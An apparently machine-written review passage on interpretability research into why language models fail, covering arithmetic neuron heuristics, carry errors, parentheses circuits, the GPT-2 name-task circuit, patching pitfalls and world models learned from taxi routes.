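| Model | Symbols | Code | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

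The smallest model did much better with words than with symbols, and the two larger models did the opposite. The larger models scored higher in every format, so this is a weak dissociation that a single shared resource could produce, and it doesn't establish that words and symbols use separate mechanisms.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested Qwen3.5-2B on multiplication and found that its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

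Sometimes the outputs point to a cause. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many wrong answers began like the answer to a sum in which one number had been shifted sideways. The shift was usually three digits in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and one digit in Google's Gemini models. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. OpenAI's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, which would explain this pattern. The explanation is based on failures, but we can check it against the tokenizer's known design. We can learn from the errors which property of the input makes the numbers hard to line up, but nothing about the components that line them up.

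### The bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) proposed an influential account of how models do short sums. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, which treats any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it must produce the whole answer in one run. They studied only sums that the model got right, and found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

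Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, when the model computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues call each pattern a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics", because no single neuron does the subtraction and many small contributions add up to the answer.

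They labelled a neuron with a candidate pattern if the sums that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the sums that fitted the pattern. They labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. They had chosen the candidate patterns by looking at the neurons' activity, so the labels alone are fairly weak evidence. The ablations are a better test. On sums that fitted a pattern, switching off every neuron with that label cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on sums that didn't fit the pattern.

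Suppose a model computes 347 + 231 = 578 using four neurons that each add one point to certain answers. The first adds its point to every answer from 560 to 579, the second to every answer from 570 to 610, the third to even answers, and the fourth to answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The correct answer, 578, scores 4, and no other number scores more than 3. But 573 ties with 578 if the third neuron is inactive, and 568 ties with it if the second is. The same neurons can therefore produce the exact answer on one sum and a near miss on another, without a separate mechanism for estimating.

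Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the real mechanism fails, comparing 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The neurons that matched a sum gave the right answer slightly less support when the model failed. The failed sums had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the errors. The researchers measured only the support for the right answer, so the comparison doesn't explain why the model gave a particular wrong answer.

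### The same sum, digit by digit

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports more organisation among these neurons. In their account, separate groups of MLP neurons, which they call digit circuits, handle the units, tens and hundreds. For 347 + 231, one group computes 7 + 1, another 4 + 3, and a third 3 + 2. This is surprising in Llama 3 8B, which receives 347 as a single token.

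Researchers looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits at one position in sums with no carries, then swapped activations between sums. If a separate circuit computes each digit, copying the units circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into the run on 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573, which keeps the first two digits of 578 and takes the last digit from 773.

A wrong answer of 573 would therefore fit both the bag of heuristics and the digit account. An inactive neuron for even answers could cause it in the bag of heuristics, and a fault in the units circuit could cause it in the digit account. The swap is more informative because, under the digit account, it should change only one digit.

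In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units circuit produced the predicted change in 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens circuit and 68.5% for the hundreds. These are good results for such a specific prediction, but the circuits aren't cleanly separated. After the units swap, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points, while that of the predicted answer rose by only 31. Another 11 points went to the answer that also took its tens digit from the other sum, and about 30 went to answers that weren't any combination of the two. The circuits are also much coarser than the 200 neurons per layer in the earlier account, since on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them.

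The two accounts may describe the same neurons. When Baeumel and colleagues inspected the 20 most digit-sensitive neurons per circuit in each layer, they found many heuristics of the earlier kind, mostly in the circuit where they would be useful. For instance, a neuron for even results was in the units circuit, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. The researchers describe this check as small and exploratory. If further checks confirm it, "bag" is slightly misleading, because the heuristics are sorted by digit.

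### Carries and near misses

If separate circuits compute each digit independently, the model needs another way to handle carries. Baeumel and colleagues tested this by copying the units activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into the run on 347 + 231 = 578. If the units circuit also passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the model seems to work out carries elsewhere.

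Carrying is a plausible source of near misses, and many of the errors that Bie and colleagues collected fit this explanation. The models often carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These errors appeared to occur independently, each with about the same probability.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the source of such slips inside Qwen3-4B, which writes its answers one digit at a time from the left. It therefore has to know about a carry before it has written the digits that cause it. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down:

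$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}.$$

Here $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the column $j$ places to the right of position $p$. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. If the model's estimate includes random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

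where $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi_p$ after the decimal point and $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. With their fitted noise of 0.05, a potential of 1.02 gives an error about 34% of the time, and a potential of 1.5 almost never does. Across 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, the off-by-one errors did cluster around whole-number potentials, and the curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

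Many kinds of noisy carry would produce such a curve, so Wen and colleagues also looked at the activations. Simple probes could read both the column sum and the carry from the final layer. The model wrote 86% of digits correctly in this test. Combining the probe's column sum with the true carry gave the correct digit 96% of the time, whereas combining the true column sum with the probe's carry did so only 90.5% of the time. This suggests that the carry is the less reliable part. Their steering experiment is less convincing. Pushing activations from a group where the digit was 4 and the carry was 1 towards a group where the digit was 5 and the carry was 2 changed the output from 4 to 5. But the groups differ in both digit and carry, so the push may have changed the digit directly.

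Bolton and colleagues tried the same explanation on multiplication, and it failed. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry curve fitted worse than a flat line, even though the wrong answers were close to the right ones. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the same parity (odd or even) as the right digit 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. The researchers infer that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

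This is a much more specific clue than closeness, but it is still based on outputs, and Bolton and colleagues leave the causal tests to future work. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and a Gemma model. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in a larger Llama model doing addition, so having such neurons may not be enough to produce this pattern in the errors.

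### Symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested whether two mechanisms explain the format gap by looking for heuristic neurons separately in each format. They ranked neurons in the second half of Llama-3-8B by how much each one affected the right answer, and kept those that ranked highly for symbols, code and words alike. Ablating these shared neurons quickly destroyed performance in all three formats, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

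The neurons also seem to do similar work in each format. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons that could be labelled received exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats, compared with an average of about 5% when Naganna and colleagues shuffled the labels. Agreement for the other operations was lower, at 20% to 25%, but still far above the shuffled results.

Their main experiment tried to repair failures on problems that the model solved when they were written as code or words but got wrong when they were written as symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one and changed nothing else. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. It repaired 80% to 85% in multiplication. In division, it repaired about 90% when the successful run used words, but the results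 were less consistent with code. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

Once they had the right values, the same neurons produced the right answer whether the problem was written in symbols or in words. If the model used separate neurons for each format, values taken from the word neurons should not have worked well in the symbol neurons. This is strong evidence against the separate mechanisms that the accuracy gap suggested, at least for the last stage of the calculation.

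It doesn't explain why the neurons had the wrong values. The researchers copied activations from a successful run on the same problem, at the last position and in the layers where the answer forms. They may therefore have copied a nearly finished answer, much as Baeumel and colleagues copied a finished digit. The original fault could lie earlier, for instance in the attention heads that deliver the two numbers to the last position. Those earlier steps might well differ between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that the heads that deliver the numbers in a plain sum aren't sufficient for word problems or code. A model could therefore process the input differently in each format but compute the answer the same way.

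An investigator could test this by copying only the attention heads' outputs from a successful run into the failed one, and letting the failed run's own neurons calculate from there. If the answer came out right, the neurons were working and the fault was in their input. The investigator could also copy activations from a successful run on different numbers. If that repaired the failures too, the neurons had lacked some general setting for arithmetic. If it didn't, they had lacked information about the particular problem. The experiment's design includes such mismatched runs, but the repair rates given earlier come only from runs on the same numbers.

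### Competing components in parentheses errors

The total support for an answer depends on harmful contributions as well as helpful ones. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied both in a simpler task, closing the parentheses in a line of code. A line such as "print(str(str(842" needs three closing parentheses. The seven models they tested have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to choose the right one. All seven were perfect when the line needed one or two, but most did badly with three or four, and GPT-2 XL got all of those wrong.

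Rai and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL makes these errors because it can't count that high. They applied the logit lens to individual attention heads and neurons and recorded which of the four tokens each one promoted most strongly. Most of them promoted the right token in only one of the four cases. The paper calls the few that were right in several cases sound, and the rest faulty. In CodeLlama-7b, one late-layer head was right almost every time in all four cases, better than the whole model's average of 96%.

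Neurons are limited here because each one can only scale or reverse a fixed pattern of changes to the token scores. When the activity of one neuron in CodeLlama is positive, it lowers the score for a single parenthesis and raises the scores for longer runs. When its activity is negative, it does the opposite. It can therefore help with one parenthesis and with four, but whenever it raises the score for four it also raises the score for three, so the model needs other components to separate those two.

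If a model has reliable components but faulty ones outweigh them, strengthening the reliable ones should fix the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the attention heads by reliability on training examples and multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to around 100% with both three and four parentheses.

This is good evidence that the model already had the information it needed. The researchers strengthened the same heads however many parentheses a line required, and accuracy on lines requiring one or two stayed almost perfect. If the change had only made longer runs more likely, accuracy on the shorter ones would have fallen. So it would have been wrong to conclude from a score of zero that the model can't count to four.

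The repair is weaker evidence about which components cause the errors. In Pythia-6.9b, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to around 100%, so a successful repair doesn't identify the faulty part. A more direct test would weaken the faulty components and leave the sound ones alone. GPT-2 Small is also a problem for the account because it continued to fail with four parentheses, although its heads looked about as reliable as those of GPT-2 Medium, which the method repaired. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

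The method helped less with arithmetic. It raised Pythia-6.9b's score on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition, perhaps because GPT-2 XL has no sound components for addition to strengthen. If so, its two scores of zero have different causes.

### Similar failures in different models

Similar failures might also have different causes in different models. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took 677 school maths problems and changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted how often a model solved the original but failed the new version. In all three models, changing the number format caused more of these failures than changing the names. In Mistral-7B, it turned 63% of the answers from right to wrong, compared with 27% for the names. These counts leave out answers that changed from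 wrong to right, so the net drop in accuracy is probably smaller.

For 60 failures in each model, the researchers copied activations at the changed positions from the original problem's run into the failed run, one layer at a time. They also tried a more general repair, adding the average difference in activations between original and reworded problems to the model's activations.

| Model | Right answers that became wrong | Repaired by copying activations | Repaired by adding the average difference |
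|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localised in Llama, where a change at a single layer can undo them, and spread over many layers in the other two models. All three models make the same kind of mistake in their outputs, so an explanation that is right for Llama could easily be wrong for Mistral.

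The contrast between the models is large, but differences in mechanism may not fully explain it. If two prompts line up token by token, restoring every changed position in an early layer is close to running the original prompt, so it should nearly always bring back the right answer. A rate of 0 in 60 is therefore suspiciously low. "$5" and "5 dollars" may not line up, in which case the copied activations would land in the wrong positions.

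A second test by Han and colleagues also fits poorly with the idea that the failures in Qwen and Mistral have no local cause. Switching off one MLP at a time repaired 29 of the 60 failures in Qwen, and switching off one layer's attention at a time repaired 27 of 60 in Mistral. Each failure had around 30 chances to be repaired, one per layer, so some of these repairs may have been luck. Repeating the test on errors unrelated to rewording would show how many repairs were due to luck.

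Even in Llama, the general repair fixed only 12.2% of the failures, and retraining three early layers fixed 11.3%. Copying activations fixed 72%, but it requires a run in which the model solved the same problem.

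## Wrong names in a sentence task: when the known circuit does not explain the errors

The arithmetic repairs show that better internal values would have fixed an error. To explain where the bad values came from, researchers need an account of the whole computation. One of the best-known accounts describes how GPT-2 small chooses between two names.

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", since John is the one giving. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 such sentences and found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

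They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this behaviour. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has already appeared, by attending to the first "John" or to the word after it. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject, here John) read this signal and change what the "name mover" heads look for, so that they attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", and raise its score. The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the repeated name's position and, to a lesser extent, which name it was.

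The circuit also contains two heads that lower the score of whichever name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Eight others are backup heads, which took over when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, so the preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

### How researchers score a circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average. They took this average over sentences with three different names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. They measured how much higher the right name's logit was than the wrong name's. This gap averaged 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit's average gap differed from that by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Researchers call this kind of score faithfulness.

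A faithfulness score based on averages can hide the errors completely. Suppose a model favours the right name by 4 points on nine sentences and the wrong name by 1 point on the tenth, for an average of 3.5. A circuit that favours the right name by 3.5 points on all ten would have perfect faithfulness but give the right answer on the sentence that the model gets wrong.

Wang and colleagues knew that their circuit was incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the circuit's gap and the full model's gap differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap of 3.56.

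### Right answers and wrong answers

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues scored circuits separately on the sentences that the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If $y$ is the right answer, $\hat{y}_M$ the model's answer and $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's, the two scores are

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y).$$

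The second score is error agreement, the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly. Separating the scores matters because GPT-2 small made only 884 errors in 100,000 test sentences, so a rule that always chose the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time without reproducing any of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested the published circuit and circuits found by three automatic methods: ACDC (also graded on InterpBench), EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance, and Edge Pruning trains a switch for each connection. The table gives the results under mean ablation. Faithfulness here is 0 when everything is ablated, 1 for the full model, and above 1 if a circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

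| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors, so all four results are worse than chance. The circuits tend to favour the right name on sentences where the model favours the wrong one. The automatic methods were designed to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, even on sentences where the model was wrong, rather than to produce right answers.

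The result depends somewhat on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing outputs with those from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, the published circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors. But it reproduced only 91.2% of the right answers, so part of the improvement may come from the circuit making more mistakes of every kind.

### Rare errors and close calls

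The rarity of errors in the name task leaves few examples for finding a circuit that reproduces them, but this can't fully explain the gap, which also appears where errors are common. Zhang and colleagues found a circuit in Google's Gemma-2 2B using a set of school science questions, 38% of which the model got wrong. With 1% of the model's connections, the circuit reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

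In the name task, raising the weight of errors to half of ACDC's search objective increased agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but reduced agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Another possibility is that the model's errors are close calls, in which the top two answers have similar scores and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with right answers that were equally close. In one set of science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of the equally close right answers and 54.9% of the errors. This circuit was unreliable on close calls in general, and no worse on errors. On an easier set of questions, some of Gemma's circuits still had gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points between errors and equally close right answers.

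Closeness explains much less of the gap in the name task. The published circuit reproduced 94.9% of the right answers that were as close as the errors, but 14.8% of the errors themselves. The gap shrank more for the EAP-IG circuit, which reproduced 81.9% of those right answers and 42.4% of the errors.

A circuit can reproduce a model's errors about as often as its right answers. In another test, a small transformer predicted the next argument in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 candidates. A circuit of eight heads, found by hand, reproduced 77.1% of the right answers and 35.8% of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced 65.6% of the right answers and 69.4% of the errors. The gap between the two rates is a poor measure on its own, because a circuit can narrow it by reproducing more errors or fewer right answers. The EAP-IG circuit did both compared with the hand-found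 one.

### Finding the missing heads

To find out what the published circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for additions that would reproduce more errors without losing many right answers. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one position in the sentence, and kept 63.

They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors (14.2%), and the extended one reproduced 169 (75.1%). Agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 sentences. On another new sample of 5,200 sentences, it fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had planned to allow.

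Adding heads can change a circuit's answers even if those heads have nothing to do with the errors, so the researchers compared the extended circuit with random extensions of matching structure. The random extensions reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. The researchers also raised the score of the repeated name in the original circuit until that circuit lost as many right answers as the extended one. This reproduced only 20% of the errors, which suggests that the added heads carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

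The original circuit of 26 heads, each at one position, was enough to account for nearly all the successes, and the researchers added 63 more to account for three-quarters of the errors. The other 56 errors remain unexplained.

One of the recovered errors was on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, but GPT-2 small ranks Courtney higher. The original circuit outputs Sara because its S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from Courtney. The added heads bring in information from the rest of the sentence, which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name.

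Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on all 137 newly reproduced errors. When they copied only the changed inhibition signal into the published circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name in 120 cases. Its heads can therefore produce these errors, but they need an input that the circuit leaves out.

Some of that input comes from the object being given. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object, the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences. When they repeated this while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads. The researchers don't know which property of a bone, or of any other object, causes the errors.

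They also found a route that doesn't start with the object. Five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the right name, making that name harder for the name movers to retrieve. Copying this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

### The "keys" failures

Another approach is to start from the failures and look for something inside the model that accompanies them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, using a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features. GPT-2 small failed on 61 of 300 sentences. The feature that best separated failures from successes was about 56 times more active on the failures, and an automatic label linked it to cryptographic keys.

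The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys" (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of the rest. Perhaps confusion between door keys and encryption keys was interfering with its choice of name.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then removed the feature's contribution at every position in the 45 sentences. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. The feature apparently indicated that the word "keys" was present.

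Two other checks counted against the explanation. A simple classifier predicted failure about as well from the raw activations (0.929 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5) as from the best 100 features (0.927). When the researchers generated new sentences with different random seeds, the model still failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" sentences, but this feature ranked first in only one of the five sets. The ablation doesn't rule out that several features together, or an earlier layer, are responsible.

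Some of the failures Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted may also not have been wrong names. They counted a success only if the model's first word was the right name, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names. This helps explain why their failure rates were so different, at about 20% and 0.9% respectively. After "gave the keys to", a model might well write "the", which Moghadasi and Ghaderi would count as a failure even if the model ranked Mary above John. The name circuit might have little to do with such failures, because Wang and colleagues built it to explain the choice between the two names.

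### When a sound claim fails the test

Suppose an investigator notices that GPT-2 small makes mistakes like the one about Courtney with some objects but not others. She claims that the object affects which name the model suppresses. Her claim looks wrong when she checks it against the published circuit, which outputs "Sara" and whose description gives the object no role. Yet it is close to what Zhang and colleagues found when they restored the missing heads. She would have rejected a sound claim because the circuit she used as ground truth had been tested almost entirely on successes.

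She can avoid this mistake by first checking whether the circuit reproduces the model's error. The published circuit did so for only 32 of the 225 errors. On the other 193 it gave the right name, so it can't explain why the model gave the wrong one, and she shouldn't count it as evidence against her claim. With only two names, a circuit can also easily reach the wrong one for a different reason than the model did, so she should also check that changing the object has the same effect on both.

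The extended circuit would be a better test of her claim, but it isn't completely independent of the failures, because Zhang and colleagues chose its heads for helping to reproduce errors. They then tested the circuit on new sentences and traced its effects by intervention, so it's still much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to a single error.

Researchers can use a circuit found by studying a model's correct answers to predict some of its errors. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model detects which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a middle sentence in which Mary had a good day, so that both names had appeared twice by the time the model had to name the person John gave the milk to. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the middle sentence repeated John instead. They concede that someone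 could have thought of this test without the circuit. The circuit also didn't fully explain how the errors arose, because the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis hadn't covered.

### Patching can open a route the model doesn't use

Much of this evidence relies on activation patching, which can itself be misleading when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the three hidden values and the output are

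$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network uses only $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but never affects the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces its value along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the value from a run on 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as intended. The patch works by using the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, which is never active in a normal run, even though the result makes the direction seem to carry the input.

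Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the name task. They patched the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but has no important role in the published circuit. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% would mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the preference for the right name (−8%). Patching one direction, which they had found by searching for the largest effect, removed 46.7% of it. When they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the figure fell to 13.5%.

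An investigator who tried only that direction would probably conclude that the MLP supplies the information about which name to avoid, and might cite the weakened preference as an induced failure that confirms this. By contrast, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that removed 140.7% of the preference and still removed 127.5% after the same correction. This fits the published circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads send the signal through the residual stream.

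Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how a network really spreads information over many neurons. They also show that the correction can reject a sound direction. In the copying network, patching $h_3$ alone correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. If the researcher first removes the part of that direction that can't affect the output, patching changes the output to only 1.8, so the test would wrongly count $h_3$ as illusory.

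They also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, since several components may contribute to the same answer, and three components with effects of this size would together change it.

Wu and colleagues are right that the correction isn't a reliable test on its own, but their example doesn't account for the difference between patching one direction and patching the whole MLP. Two signals inside the MLP that normally cancel out could also produce this difference, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely in so many layers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that the two sides have different goals. A direction that changes the answer is useful for controlling the model whether or not the model normally uses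 it. But to explain an error that occurred without any patching, the direction must have been active at the time.

### More than one circuit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, mentioned earlier, gives an idea of how many circuits can reproduce one behaviour. One of its experiments used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly, and each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average.

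Two circuits that predict a network's successes equally well can still make different predictions about its failures. In the name task, the published circuit and the EAP-IG circuit reproduced almost the same share of right answers, but one reproduced 15.2% of the errors and the other 41.7%. Errors can therefore help researchers choose between circuits that otherwise look equally good. For some purposes, though, an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it helps people predict or control the network.

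Another reply is that circuits that look different may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, so they can distinguish mechanisms in at least some models.

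Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about the name task itself. He varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as the ablation method, and obtained 7,561 results from GPT-2 small. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common result was a circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common was one mainly in the late layers. The circuits also behaved differently, with a functional agreement of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

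Some of this disagreement probably comes from poor circuits. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and more than half passed a check that rejected almost nothing. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, his descriptions disagreed for 27% of pairs, against 42% for random circuits. The circuits do contain information about the model, but an investigator who tests her claim against only one of them could reach a conclusion that depends on the chosen settings.

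The problem may be worse for failures than for successes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. It reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. If a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, an investigator will have more circuits to choose from when explaining its errors than when explaining its correct answers.

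## Failures read as missing knowledge: street maps, board games and medical triage

A model that does well in familiar conditions but fails after a small change may still have an internal representation of the subject, though people often conclude that it has only picked up surface patterns from its training data. GPT-2 XL's parentheses errors show that this conclusion can be wrong, since strengthening a few attention heads was enough to fix nearly all of them.

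A world model is an internal representation of a domain and its rules. Researchers often look for one in models trained on street routes or board games, where they can compare the model's outputs and internal activity with the real map or board.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, but no map. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third on random walks.

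All three models produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time on new pairs of places, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
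|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest under varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about two-thirds of routes of that length would contain no detour. If the test routes were about as long, nearly every route with even one detour failed.

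Vafa and colleagues also used an algorithm to draw the street map that a model's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map from the random-walk model had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain the strange streets.

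The impossible map came from the model that handled detours best, so it can't explain why the other two collapsed. It was also drawn from the model's outputs, which show that the routes don't fit any sensible street plan. But a model that stored no map and chose each turn by rules of thumb could produce the same drawing.

A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-route model, 99% in the random-walk model and 10% in an untrained model. So even a model whose performance collapsed under detours had information about its location on ordinary routes. But it may have inferred that location from the origin, the destination and the number of turns so far, rather than by following each turn. Those three facts nearly determine the location on a shortest route, but a model that relied on them would lose track of its location after a detour.

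Running the same probe after a detour would help separate these possibilities. If the probe still found the right intersection, the model would represent its location correctly but produce bad turns. If the probe didn't find it, the model probably no longer represented its location correctly.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

The models' near-perfect scores on ordinary routes are also less informative than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

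Longer continuations can test whether a model tracks the state of the game or route. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both, so a model that tracks the state should accept the same ones. When the test covered only the next turn, the random-walk model passed every time. With longer continuations, it passed only half the time, and the shortest-route model passed 10% of the time.

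### Two Othello models

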